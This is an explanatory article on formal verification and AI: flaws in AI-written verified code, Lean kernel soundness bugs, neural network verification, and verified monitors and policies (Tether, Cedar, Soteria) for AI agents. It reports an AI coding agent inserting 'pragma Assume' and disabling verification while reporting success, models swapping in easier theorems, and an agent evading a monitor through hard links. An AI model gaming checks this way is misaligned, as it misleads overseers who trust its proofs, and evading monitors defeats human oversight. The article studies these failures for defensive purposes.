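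Another module implements FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The proof covered run-time errors, and the code gave the right results on the official test values for the smallest size. Only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

In both cases the evidence came from outside the project, from either someone else's program or published test values. Philipp warns that an agent writing both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

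An agent may also avoid a difficult proof by reducing what the verifier checks. While working on ML-KEM, the key-agreement method that Apple also verified, the agent couldn't prove some of the conditions. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and had the agent's instructions changed to forbid it. The agent later used another setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`, to exclude many parts of the code from verification.

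Philipp couldn't ban that setting outright, because code that interacts with the operating system needs it. He still relies on written instructions and human review to prevent its misuse. CryptoProver's model had also failed to follow written rules, so its developers added automatic checks. For SPARK, a script could allow the setting only in files that a person has approved.

### Code outside the proof

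lean-zip is a library for compressing files and reading compressed ones. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison of Lean FRO built it between February and April 2026 with about 660 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its main theorem states that for any input under one gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so on its own it doesn't show that the output is any smaller or that other programs can read it.

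The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April. A Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to other software and watch for crashes. The author had removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other faults:

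- **The archive reader.** A ZIP file states how much data it contains. lean-zip asked for that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file, so a file of 156 bytes that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program crash.
- **Lean's runtime.** This is the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, for instance to reserve memory. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a program to read far more than that into them.

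Neither fault contradicts the theorem. The archive reader had no theorems, and the proofs assumed the runtime was correct. The post describes the stripped copy as "purely the verified code", although it included the archive reader. If a specialist can misjudge what a proof covers, ordinary users will too. A tool that lists every function without a theorem would make the gaps easier to see.

### Why one false theorem proves everything

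A checker that accepts one false theorem can be made to accept any theorem. Suppose it accepted 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers a and b are equal. Then 0 = 7, so the checker would accept a proof that the program returning 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] returns the largest number.

The same argument works for statements that have nothing to do with numbers. Suppose A and "not A" both have proofs, and let B be any statement. A implies that at least one of A and B is true. "Not A" rules out A, so B must be true.

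Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a real example. Lean can evaluate an expression by the rules of its logic, or it can compile and run it, which is faster. The security company found a text operation for which the two methods disagreed. When the operation requested one byte at an enormous position in a text, the logic gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Together, these results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction in a few lines. Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

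This wasn't a bug in the kernel. A proof that uses compiled code depends on an extra axiom, which in effect states that the compiler is right. Lean has a command that lists all the axioms behind a theorem. Anthropic had announced a genuine proof of Fermat's theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that many lines, so anyone deciding whether to believe such a proof depends on the kernel and on commands like the one that lists axioms.

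### Bugs in the kernel

A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Ramana Kumar produced it with the help of AI and published it on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes at length from De Moura's postmortem, which explains the cause of the bug. Lean users can define data types that contain themselves, such as a tree made of a node with a list of smaller trees. To handle these types, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition. If the container (here the list) had a parameter it never used, the expression supplied for that parameter disappeared before the kernel checked it, so a nonsensical expression could get through. Lean's normal interface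 catches such expressions, so only programs that send definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the bug.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated bug that caused it to accept that expression, so the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the two bugs were discovered so close together, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

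Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs between July and September, and people working with AI found at least five of them:

- Patrick Hulin found one with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026) of 22 July.
- The second was the bug behind the Collatz file.
- Lean's notes for August (2026) list three more, without describing how anyone found them.
- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models, as Lean's notes for September (2026) explain.

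Selsam's first bug was in the kernel's record of which expressions it had already found equal, and it made some results depend on the order of the checks. The second made the kernel skip a rule when it couldn't determine whether something was a proposition. The third was in the runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of how many places use each piece of data. An input could push the count past its maximum, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with 18 gigabytes of available memory, this led to a proof of a contradiction. A fault in the runtime can therefore affect proofs as well as the programs they are about.

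Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of its serious bugs. In one from 2015, if a type had more than 256 values, a fast evaluator inside the kernel could confuse two of them, which is enough to prove a contradiction.

An author is unlikely to trigger any of Selsam's bugs by accident, because each needs a specially constructed input. The bugs matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, and Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attacks. A false proof about software may also be harder to notice than the Collatz file. People examined that file closely because it appeared to settle a famous problem, but a library's users might not examine a false proof that the library is secure, since they already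 hoped it was.

### Defences against false proofs

The simplest defence is to list the axioms a proof depends on. In Lean, an ordinary proof should need at most three standard ones. Any other axiom is a reason to look closer, whether it marks an unfinished step, was invented by a model, or is the compiler axiom behind the false Fermat proof. The check takes seconds, but it can't reveal a kernel bug, because the kernel would accept the false step as valid without an axiom.

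A second, independent checker can help with kernel bugs. The table shows how two other checkers for Lean handled four of the bugs. Lean4lean is a checker written in Lean itself.

| Bug in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Not affected, but an older version accepted Kumar's file because of a second bug | Had the same bug |
| Remembered comparisons (September) | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
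| Skipped rule for propositions (September) | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflowing counter (September) | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

An up-to-date version of nanoda would have stopped three of the four. Two checkers are much better than one against accidental mistakes, because they rarely fail on the same input. They add less protection against a system that searches for whatever both accept. Lean's notes on the July bug (2026) recommend keeping nanoda up to date for this reason.

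Checkers also share mistakes when their authors copy from one another. Lean4lean had the July bug because its code for such types was translated from the official kernel. Its advantage is that people can prove theorems about it in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs that parts of the checker are correct, and the work exposed one soundness bug. But a partly verified checker can still have bugs in its unverified parts.

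Newer checkers avoid copying older ones. Kiota, for example, was written from scratch in Rust and derives some facts that other checkers read from the proof file. According to Lean's results page, *Checker "kiota"*, it checked Lean's main mathematics library in 37 minutes and gave no wrong answers, though it reached no verdict on a few tests.

### Defences against weak statements

None of these checkers can determine whether a theorem means what people think it means. One way to find out is to run the postcondition as code on right and wrong answers, as with Naur's program. This test exposes the flaw in `MaxCorrect`, which accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty and colleagues applied the test and a check of the precondition to the 1,316 programs from their second benchmark that were verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (41%) passed both checks.

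Many of these programs may well be correct, but a weak specification limits what their proofs establish. Someone could later introduce a bug, and the proof would still pass. The test would also have missed the swapped values in SSH unless one of its examples involved the keys.

Human reviewers can compare a specification with the published standard, as experts did for every specification in Google DeepMind's Signal proof. This works well for finding wrong statements, such as a formula with the wrong constant, but missing statements are harder to find. A reviewer of Philipp's SSH module would have had to go through the standard's requirements one by one and check which theorem covers each. That takes longer than reading the specification, but it would have shown that no theorem covered the order of the values.

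The person or system that writes the goal should also be separate from the one that writes the proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead. The change can be hard to see. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If a model defined "prime" to mean "odd", the theorem would read the same, but the proof would take one line, because n = 1 + (n − 1) and both terms are odd when n is even.

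Lean's guide recommends a tool called Comparator for untrusted proofs. The user writes the theorem in a "challenge" file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where it can't alter anything else, and rechecks it with Lean's kernel. Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves that theorem. According to its documentation, nobody had independently tested the tool against malicious inputs. Comparator didn't protect against the July kernel bug because it used the same kernel, but users can add nanoda as a second checker.

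The challenge file has to be right, including any definitions it uses, so for Goldbach's conjecture a person would have to write or read the definition of "prime". For a program, the file would contain the specification of the public functions and the semantics of the language. A model can write all the intermediate claims without anyone reading them, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false claim, and a true but useless claim does no harm.

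## Can a neural network itself be verified?

A neural network is in one respect an easy program to verify, because its semantics is fully known. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to each result. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

Neural networks lack a specification and a structure for the proof. People train networks to recognise cats because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and a proof would need that description. In the division program, q counts the subtractions, and the invariant expresses that purpose. The numbers in the middle of a network come from training, and nobody gave them a purpose, so there is no obvious statement to attach to them.

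### Local robustness

Researchers mostly verify properties that they can state without defining the right answer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For images, δ is often 1/255, which lets every colour value go up or down by one step, a change too small to see. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Each can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives about 10^1,466 images, too many to test.

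A robust network can still be wrong. One that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, and one that mislabels x may give the same wrong label to everything nearby. A network that can tell cats from dogs also can't be robust everywhere, because its label has to change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and it isn't robust at inputs next to that boundary.

### Bounding the output

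To prove robustness, a verifier shows that the score for the original label stays above every other score. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which is abstract interpretation with one interval per neuron (a neuron is one of the numbers in a layer). It is fast, but the bounds can be very loose. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and a network computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The two ReLU outputs are always equal, so their difference, y, is always 0. But interval analysis gives each output the range 0 to 1 without recording that both depend on the same x, so it can only bound y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

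A linear relaxation instead bounds each neuron by straight lines in terms of the inputs. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so the verifier computes y = x − x = 0, which is exact. The harder case is an x between −1 and 1, where ReLU has a corner at 0. There ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2. So y is at most

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2,

and by symmetry at least −1/2. Intervals would again give −1 to 1. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, and either extreme would give a bound of 1 here, so good verifiers search for the best slopes.

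Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, and if x ≥ 0, both output x, so y is exactly 0 in each case. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases, but a verifier usually needs far fewer, because many neurons keep the same sign for all the inputs being checked.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network's output fall in another given range. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem (here, by running the network on the input), but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

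The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this kind consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can evaluate this clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three alternatives is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. If none is true, the result is 0. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (An extra part of the network excludes inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

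This is a much weaker obstacle than undecidability. In exact arithmetic, branch-and-bound on the ReLUs always reaches an answer eventually. Networks trained for a practical task may also be easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles.

### The aircraft networks of 2017

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10^90 cases.

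Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. During the search, a ReLU's input and output may temporarily fail to match. Reluplex repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

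Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.

It also found two kinds of counterexample. One network gave advice that was inconsistent with the original table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining. Another 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away. People then decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the specification was wrong, because the networks are meant to favour the advice they gave a moment earlier.

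These proofs cover only the advice. Proving that an aircraft following it avoids a collision would also require a description of how both aircraft move. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues stated that they couldn't guarantee its soundness.

### The yearly competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen tools competed in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN, which runs linear relaxations and branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won both years.

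In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate doesn't carry over to questions about neural networks in general, because the people who propose the competition's questions choose networks and time limits that give the tools a chance. Progress since 2017 is still clear from the ACAS Xu questions, some of which originally took days and for which the competition now allows 116 seconds each.

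Vibecheck came second. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. In comparison, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one.

When one of these tools reports that a property holds, it normally doesn't supply a proof that a small kernel could check, so users have to trust the whole tool. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually. For now, they include some questions with known answers, such as 100 networks built from logic puzzles, half of which are solvable.

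Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on floating-point numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and a fixed version of the software computes the output. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a borderline case can still depend on how a particular machine rounds.

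Proofs also remain out of reach for many ordinary images. One team used the best known training methods to produce image classifiers that are easy to verify, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Images and permitted change | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
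| TinyImageNet (200 kinds), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even in the first row, provability comes with lower accuracy. A wider version of the first network labelled more images correctly (85.4%), but the verifier proved fewer of them robust (60.3%) and ran out of time on 14% of the images.

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters (the constants set by training) to 138 million. VGG-16, an image classifier added in 2022, was still the largest in 2026. Its size is a little misleading, since some of the 18 questions about it allow only one pixel to change.

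### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input, so the errors in the bounds multiply too. The competition includes two image transformers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

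For text, it is unclear what counts as a small change. One set of questions in the competition concerns messages to chatbots, including users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers collected rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing their lists, and asked for a proof that every point in the box gets the right label. Such a proof doesn't cover a new rewording that may fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

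Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. To understand such models, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one layer, with "features" that people can label, and then read the labels instead of the layer. Ladner and Althoff proved bounds on how far the imitation can differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. They didn't try to prove anything about the model's answers. They handled each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

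For one layer, a special training method reduced the proved bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20. The model itself is probably part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. A better verifier wouldn't help in those cases, because the robustness property is false.

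*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a new method certified 85.4% of 480 queries at a small radius for GPT-2's first attention layer. Plain intervals certified 8.5% and a linear relaxation 0.2%, whereas on small models the linear relaxation did better than intervals. But a search for counterexamples found none for just 44.8% of the queries. A sound method can't certify more queries than are stable, so either the 85.4% or the 44.8% must be wrong, unless they count different things.

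### Statistical certificates

Some methods give up certainty in order to handle larger networks. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if one label wins with a probability p above one half, the winner stays the same for every input within a distance of

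σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". Then p is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence, and the formula gives a distance of about 0.6. For a 32 × 32 image, that is enough to change every colour value by nearly 3/255. The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or complexity. But the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote, not to the network on its own.

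Conformal prediction, which the competition tool NNV uses for larger networks, gives a weaker guarantee. It runs the network on randomly chosen inputs and computes a range that should contain the outputs for, say, 99% of further inputs chosen the same way. This is useful against random disturbances, but an attacker can look for an input in the other 1%. A proof for all inputs, or a correct smoothing certificate, rules out any such input within the stated distance.

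### Proofs based on how a network works

The methods so far treat a network's neurons as numbers without meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the neurons do, and their findings might supply the missing invariants. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses this kind of understanding to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, each with a single attention layer, at finding the largest of K numbers.

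Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4. Running the network on all 64^4 lists, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. If someone discovers that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check how much more attention the network gives one number than another for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and combine the results. This takes far less computation, but the proof must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so its lower bound on accuracy may be below the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this also provides a test of explanations, since more faithful ones lead to shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

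The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was that small errors without any pattern add up, and this gets worse in deeper networks. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound on the error after ten layers is about 10, roughly a thousand times the bound after one.

Until recently, people also had to write a separate proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure that could avoid this by turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe several layers of another network with one shared set of features. The researchers tried the procedure on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They got a vacuous bound for the whole model, but meaningful bounds within single layers of one type. The approach has moved from toy tasks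 to parts of a small language model, but not to a complete one.

### Learned algorithms as ordinary code

Another approach is to extract the algorithm a network has learned, write it as an ordinary program and verify that program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed using mechanistic interpretability to generate such programs.

Suppose a network reads two binary numbers from right to left, one pair of digits at a time, and outputs their sum. It has to store whether there is a carry. If its internal numbers always fall into one of two clusters, these probably stand for "no carry" and "carry". A table with eight rows, one for each combination of two digits and a carry, can then replace the network. After k steps of the resulting program, the digits written so far, plus 2^k if there is a carry, equal the sum of the parts already read. The methods for ordinary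 loops can prove this invariant.

Users don't have to show that the program matches the network, because they can run the program instead. But this works only if the task has a compact algorithm and a specification to check the program against. Someone who can specify addition could also write the program directly, or ask a language model to write it. There may be no short program for recognising cats or answering questions.

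Later work has turned to explaining transformers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites the 2024 proposal and uses generated programs to explain attention. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automatically discovering circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, with provable guarantees. Explaining one part of a network with a program is still far from replacing the whole network with verified code.

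### The distance to frontier models

The companies behind the most capable models generally don't publish their parameter counts, but openly available models had reached a trillion parameters by 2025. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 has and about 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's image transformers.

Faster verifiers could narrow this gap, but they wouldn't supply a specification. A language model produces an answer in a loop, running the network on the text so far, adding one token, and repeating until the answer is complete. Proving something about the whole answer would require an invariant for that loop, such as "the text so far contains no usable instructions for making a weapon", and nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

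## Can verified software around an AI system bound what it does?

A language model can delete a file or send an email only through an ordinary program that carries out the action. Engineers can add a check to this program and prove the check correct without proving anything about the model. Similarly, the seL4 proof shows that the kernel is correct without proving anything about the programs that run on it.

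### A monitor with two states

Suppose an agent must not send any network message after it has read a confidential file. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used nearly the same rule to illustrate a security automaton, a machine that follows a run step by step:

```
start ──> CLEAN ──── read a confidential file ────> EXPOSED

CLEAN:    every other step leads back to CLEAN
EXPOSED:  every step except sending a message leads back to EXPOSED
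```

EXPOSED has no arrow for sending a message, so the monitor stops the run if the agent tries. As a program, the monitor is a short loop:

```
exposed := false;
while the agent is running do
  a := the agent's next proposed step;
  if exposed and a sends a message then stop the agent
  else (carry out a; if a reads a confidential file then exposed := true)
```

The invariant is that `exposed` is true if the agent has read a confidential file, and that no message has followed such a read. If the action `a` sends a message and the monitor carries it out, `exposed` was false, so by the invariant the agent had read nothing confidential. If `a` reads a confidential file, `exposed` is true at the end of the pass. Other steps don't affect the invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses `a`, so the agent can contain a network of any size.

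The proof assumes that no single step both reads and sends. But one command can read a confidential file and upload it, and the monitor would allow this because `exposed` is still false when the check runs. The result depends on what counts as one step, as it does when two processes share a variable.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind, which sees only the steps so far and can stop the run, can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must stop a run that would be unacceptable if it ended now, even if a later step could have put things right. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. A requirement that meets both conditions is a safety property.

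In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. After the payment, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller may do nothing. Later researchers showed that monitors can enforce somewhat more if they can also hold back or insert steps. For example, such a monitor could hold the payment until the seller has provided the service.

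There are even safety properties, such as deadlines, that a monitor can't enforce by stopping the program. The monitor can detect that someone has waited too long, but it can't prevent this, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Secrecy is also difficult to enforce because a leak may show only when someone compares two runs. Suppose a confidential file contains "yes" or "no", and the agent posts "hello" in the morning if the file contains "yes" and in the afternoon if it contains "no". Neither run looks suspicious on its own. Schneider's theorem therefore rules out a monitor that stops exactly the runs that leak. The two-state monitor instead enforces the stricter rule that the agent sends nothing after reading the file.

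Stricter rules also stop harmless work, so any report of violations prevented needs a figure for the useful work lost.

### Shields for systems that learn

A reinforcement learning system has to try actions, some of which may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed putting a shield between the learner and its environment to prevent actions that would violate a specification. An algorithm generates the shield from the specification and a simplified model of the environment.

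A shield has to check further ahead than the two-state monitor does. Suppose a cart is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step. On each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1, and then it moves at the new speed. If it speeds up, it moves 4 metres and is 1 metre from the wall. Even if it brakes on the next step, it will move 3 metres and hit the wall. A monitor that blocked only the step that hits the wall would therefore act too late.

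A cart with speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop. The shield keeps the distance to the wall at least that large, and braking always preserves this invariant. At speed 3 the cart needs 3 metres to stop and is 5 metres from the wall, so it is safe. Speeding up to 4 would leave it 1 metre from the wall and needing 6 metres to stop, so the shield blocks that action.

In the 2017 experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe. If an icy floor makes the cart's brakes half as effective, its invariant no longer protects it.

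Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers seldom know the relevant behaviour of the environment exactly. Their shield uses a range of possible probabilities for each outcome and keeps the chance of meeting the specification above a chosen level, even in the worst case within those ranges. It allows every strategy that is safe in this sense. If designers estimate the ranges from samples, there is a small chance that the true probabilities lie outside them and the guarantee fails.

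### Code that arrives with a proof

A monitor checks a program while it runs. Proof-carrying code lets a computer check a program from an untrusted source before running it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described the method for operating systems:

1. The kernel publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the bytes of the network packet it receives.
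2. The author of the program sends the machine code along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is correct.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or whether they can be trusted. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches and the kernel rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) reports several case studies in which the receiving computer could check such proofs quickly and easily.

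According to Necula and Lee, the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. AI systems have since made many proofs about code much easier to produce, so a computer could require an agent to supply a proof with every script it writes. The proof would cover the script, but not the agent's reasons for writing it or what the agent does with the results.

### Policy languages

Most organisations want to change their rules without rewriting the program that enforces them. They can write the rules in a policy language, which a separate engine applies to each request. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one such language. This rule lets an agent delete files in one folder:

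```
permit(
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"DeleteFile",
  resource in Folder::"scratch"
);
```

Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, so the agent can't delete files anywhere else unless another rule permits it. If a `forbid` rule also applies, it overrides the permission.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, proved these two properties and several others in Lean. Cedar's "verified engine" consists of a 1,673-line model, which the proofs cover, and a separate 15,693-line Rust implementation, which customers run. The team tests the Rust code against the model every day with millions of random requests. They chose this approach because they found the tools for verifying Rust too limited at the time. The proofs uncovered 4 bugs and the tests another 21. Ten of those 21 were disagreements between the Rust code and the model, and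 eight were in parts that had no model, such as the parser.

Even a perfect engine would enforce a bad policy. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough that an SMT solver can compare policies. Given an old policy and a new one, the solver can prove that both allow the same requests or find a request that only one of them allows. This can catch accidental changes, but the old policy may also have been wrong.

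Cedar examines one request at a time, so it can't express a rule about what an agent did earlier, such as the one in the two-state monitor. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to past requests and their results. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in such rules. Suppose a policy limits an agent's total transfers to $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the policy adds up completed transfers, all three go through because the total is still zero. Changing one word in the policy so that it adds up requested transfers instead would block the third.

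Cedar's solver can't analyse rules about the past, so nobody can use it to check a set of rules that contains one. In the version that AWS offers for agents, these rules apply only to the history of a single session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. An agent that reads a file in one session and sends a message in the next wouldn't break a rule against sending after reading.

### Policies for agents that run commands

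Coding agents are harder to monitor because a single command can start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network messages. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into simple steps such as "copy" and "upload". A monitor written in Lean then decides whether to keep or discard the results.

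Tether also gives every file a label, so it doesn't have to ban all messages after one confidential read. Suppose an agent runs three commands:

1. It uploads a harmless report. Tether allows this.
2. It copies a confidential inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report confidential.
3. It runs the first command again. Tether blocks it.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy, for example that data labelled secret never reaches the agent. They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some of which pursued a harmful goal alongside their ordinary task. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands of Anthropic's coding agent:

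| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its usual rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent made edits to protected files that weren't part of the task, and in 7 it contacted undeclared websites. A user might want Tether to block those 57. In the other 17, the agent opened secret files, for instance while searching the whole disk for a word. Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents.

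The perfect score covers only attacks whose steps Tether can track, so it excludes those that used databases or background processes. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may block more harmless work on unfamiliar tasks. Attacks are also rare in ordinary use. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would mean about 470 false alarms for each attack.

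Tether's proofs cover sequences of simple steps, but the translation into those steps has only been tested. An AI agent instructed to get past an early version of Tether succeeded in 40% of its attempts. One gap was that Tether did not track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the agent no longer succeeded.

### Policies for agents that serve customers

Other systems check calls to specific tools, such as one that cancels an airline booking. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write a plan before it acts. Dafny checks whether every path through the plan obeys the policy, and the agent revises the plan if the check fails. A monitor then checks each action, because the agent may depart from its plan or have started without a fully verified one.

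One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. A monitor without a plan can block a cancellation when this check is missing, but the agent may not know what to do next. With Soteria, the agent can look up the missing step in its plan.

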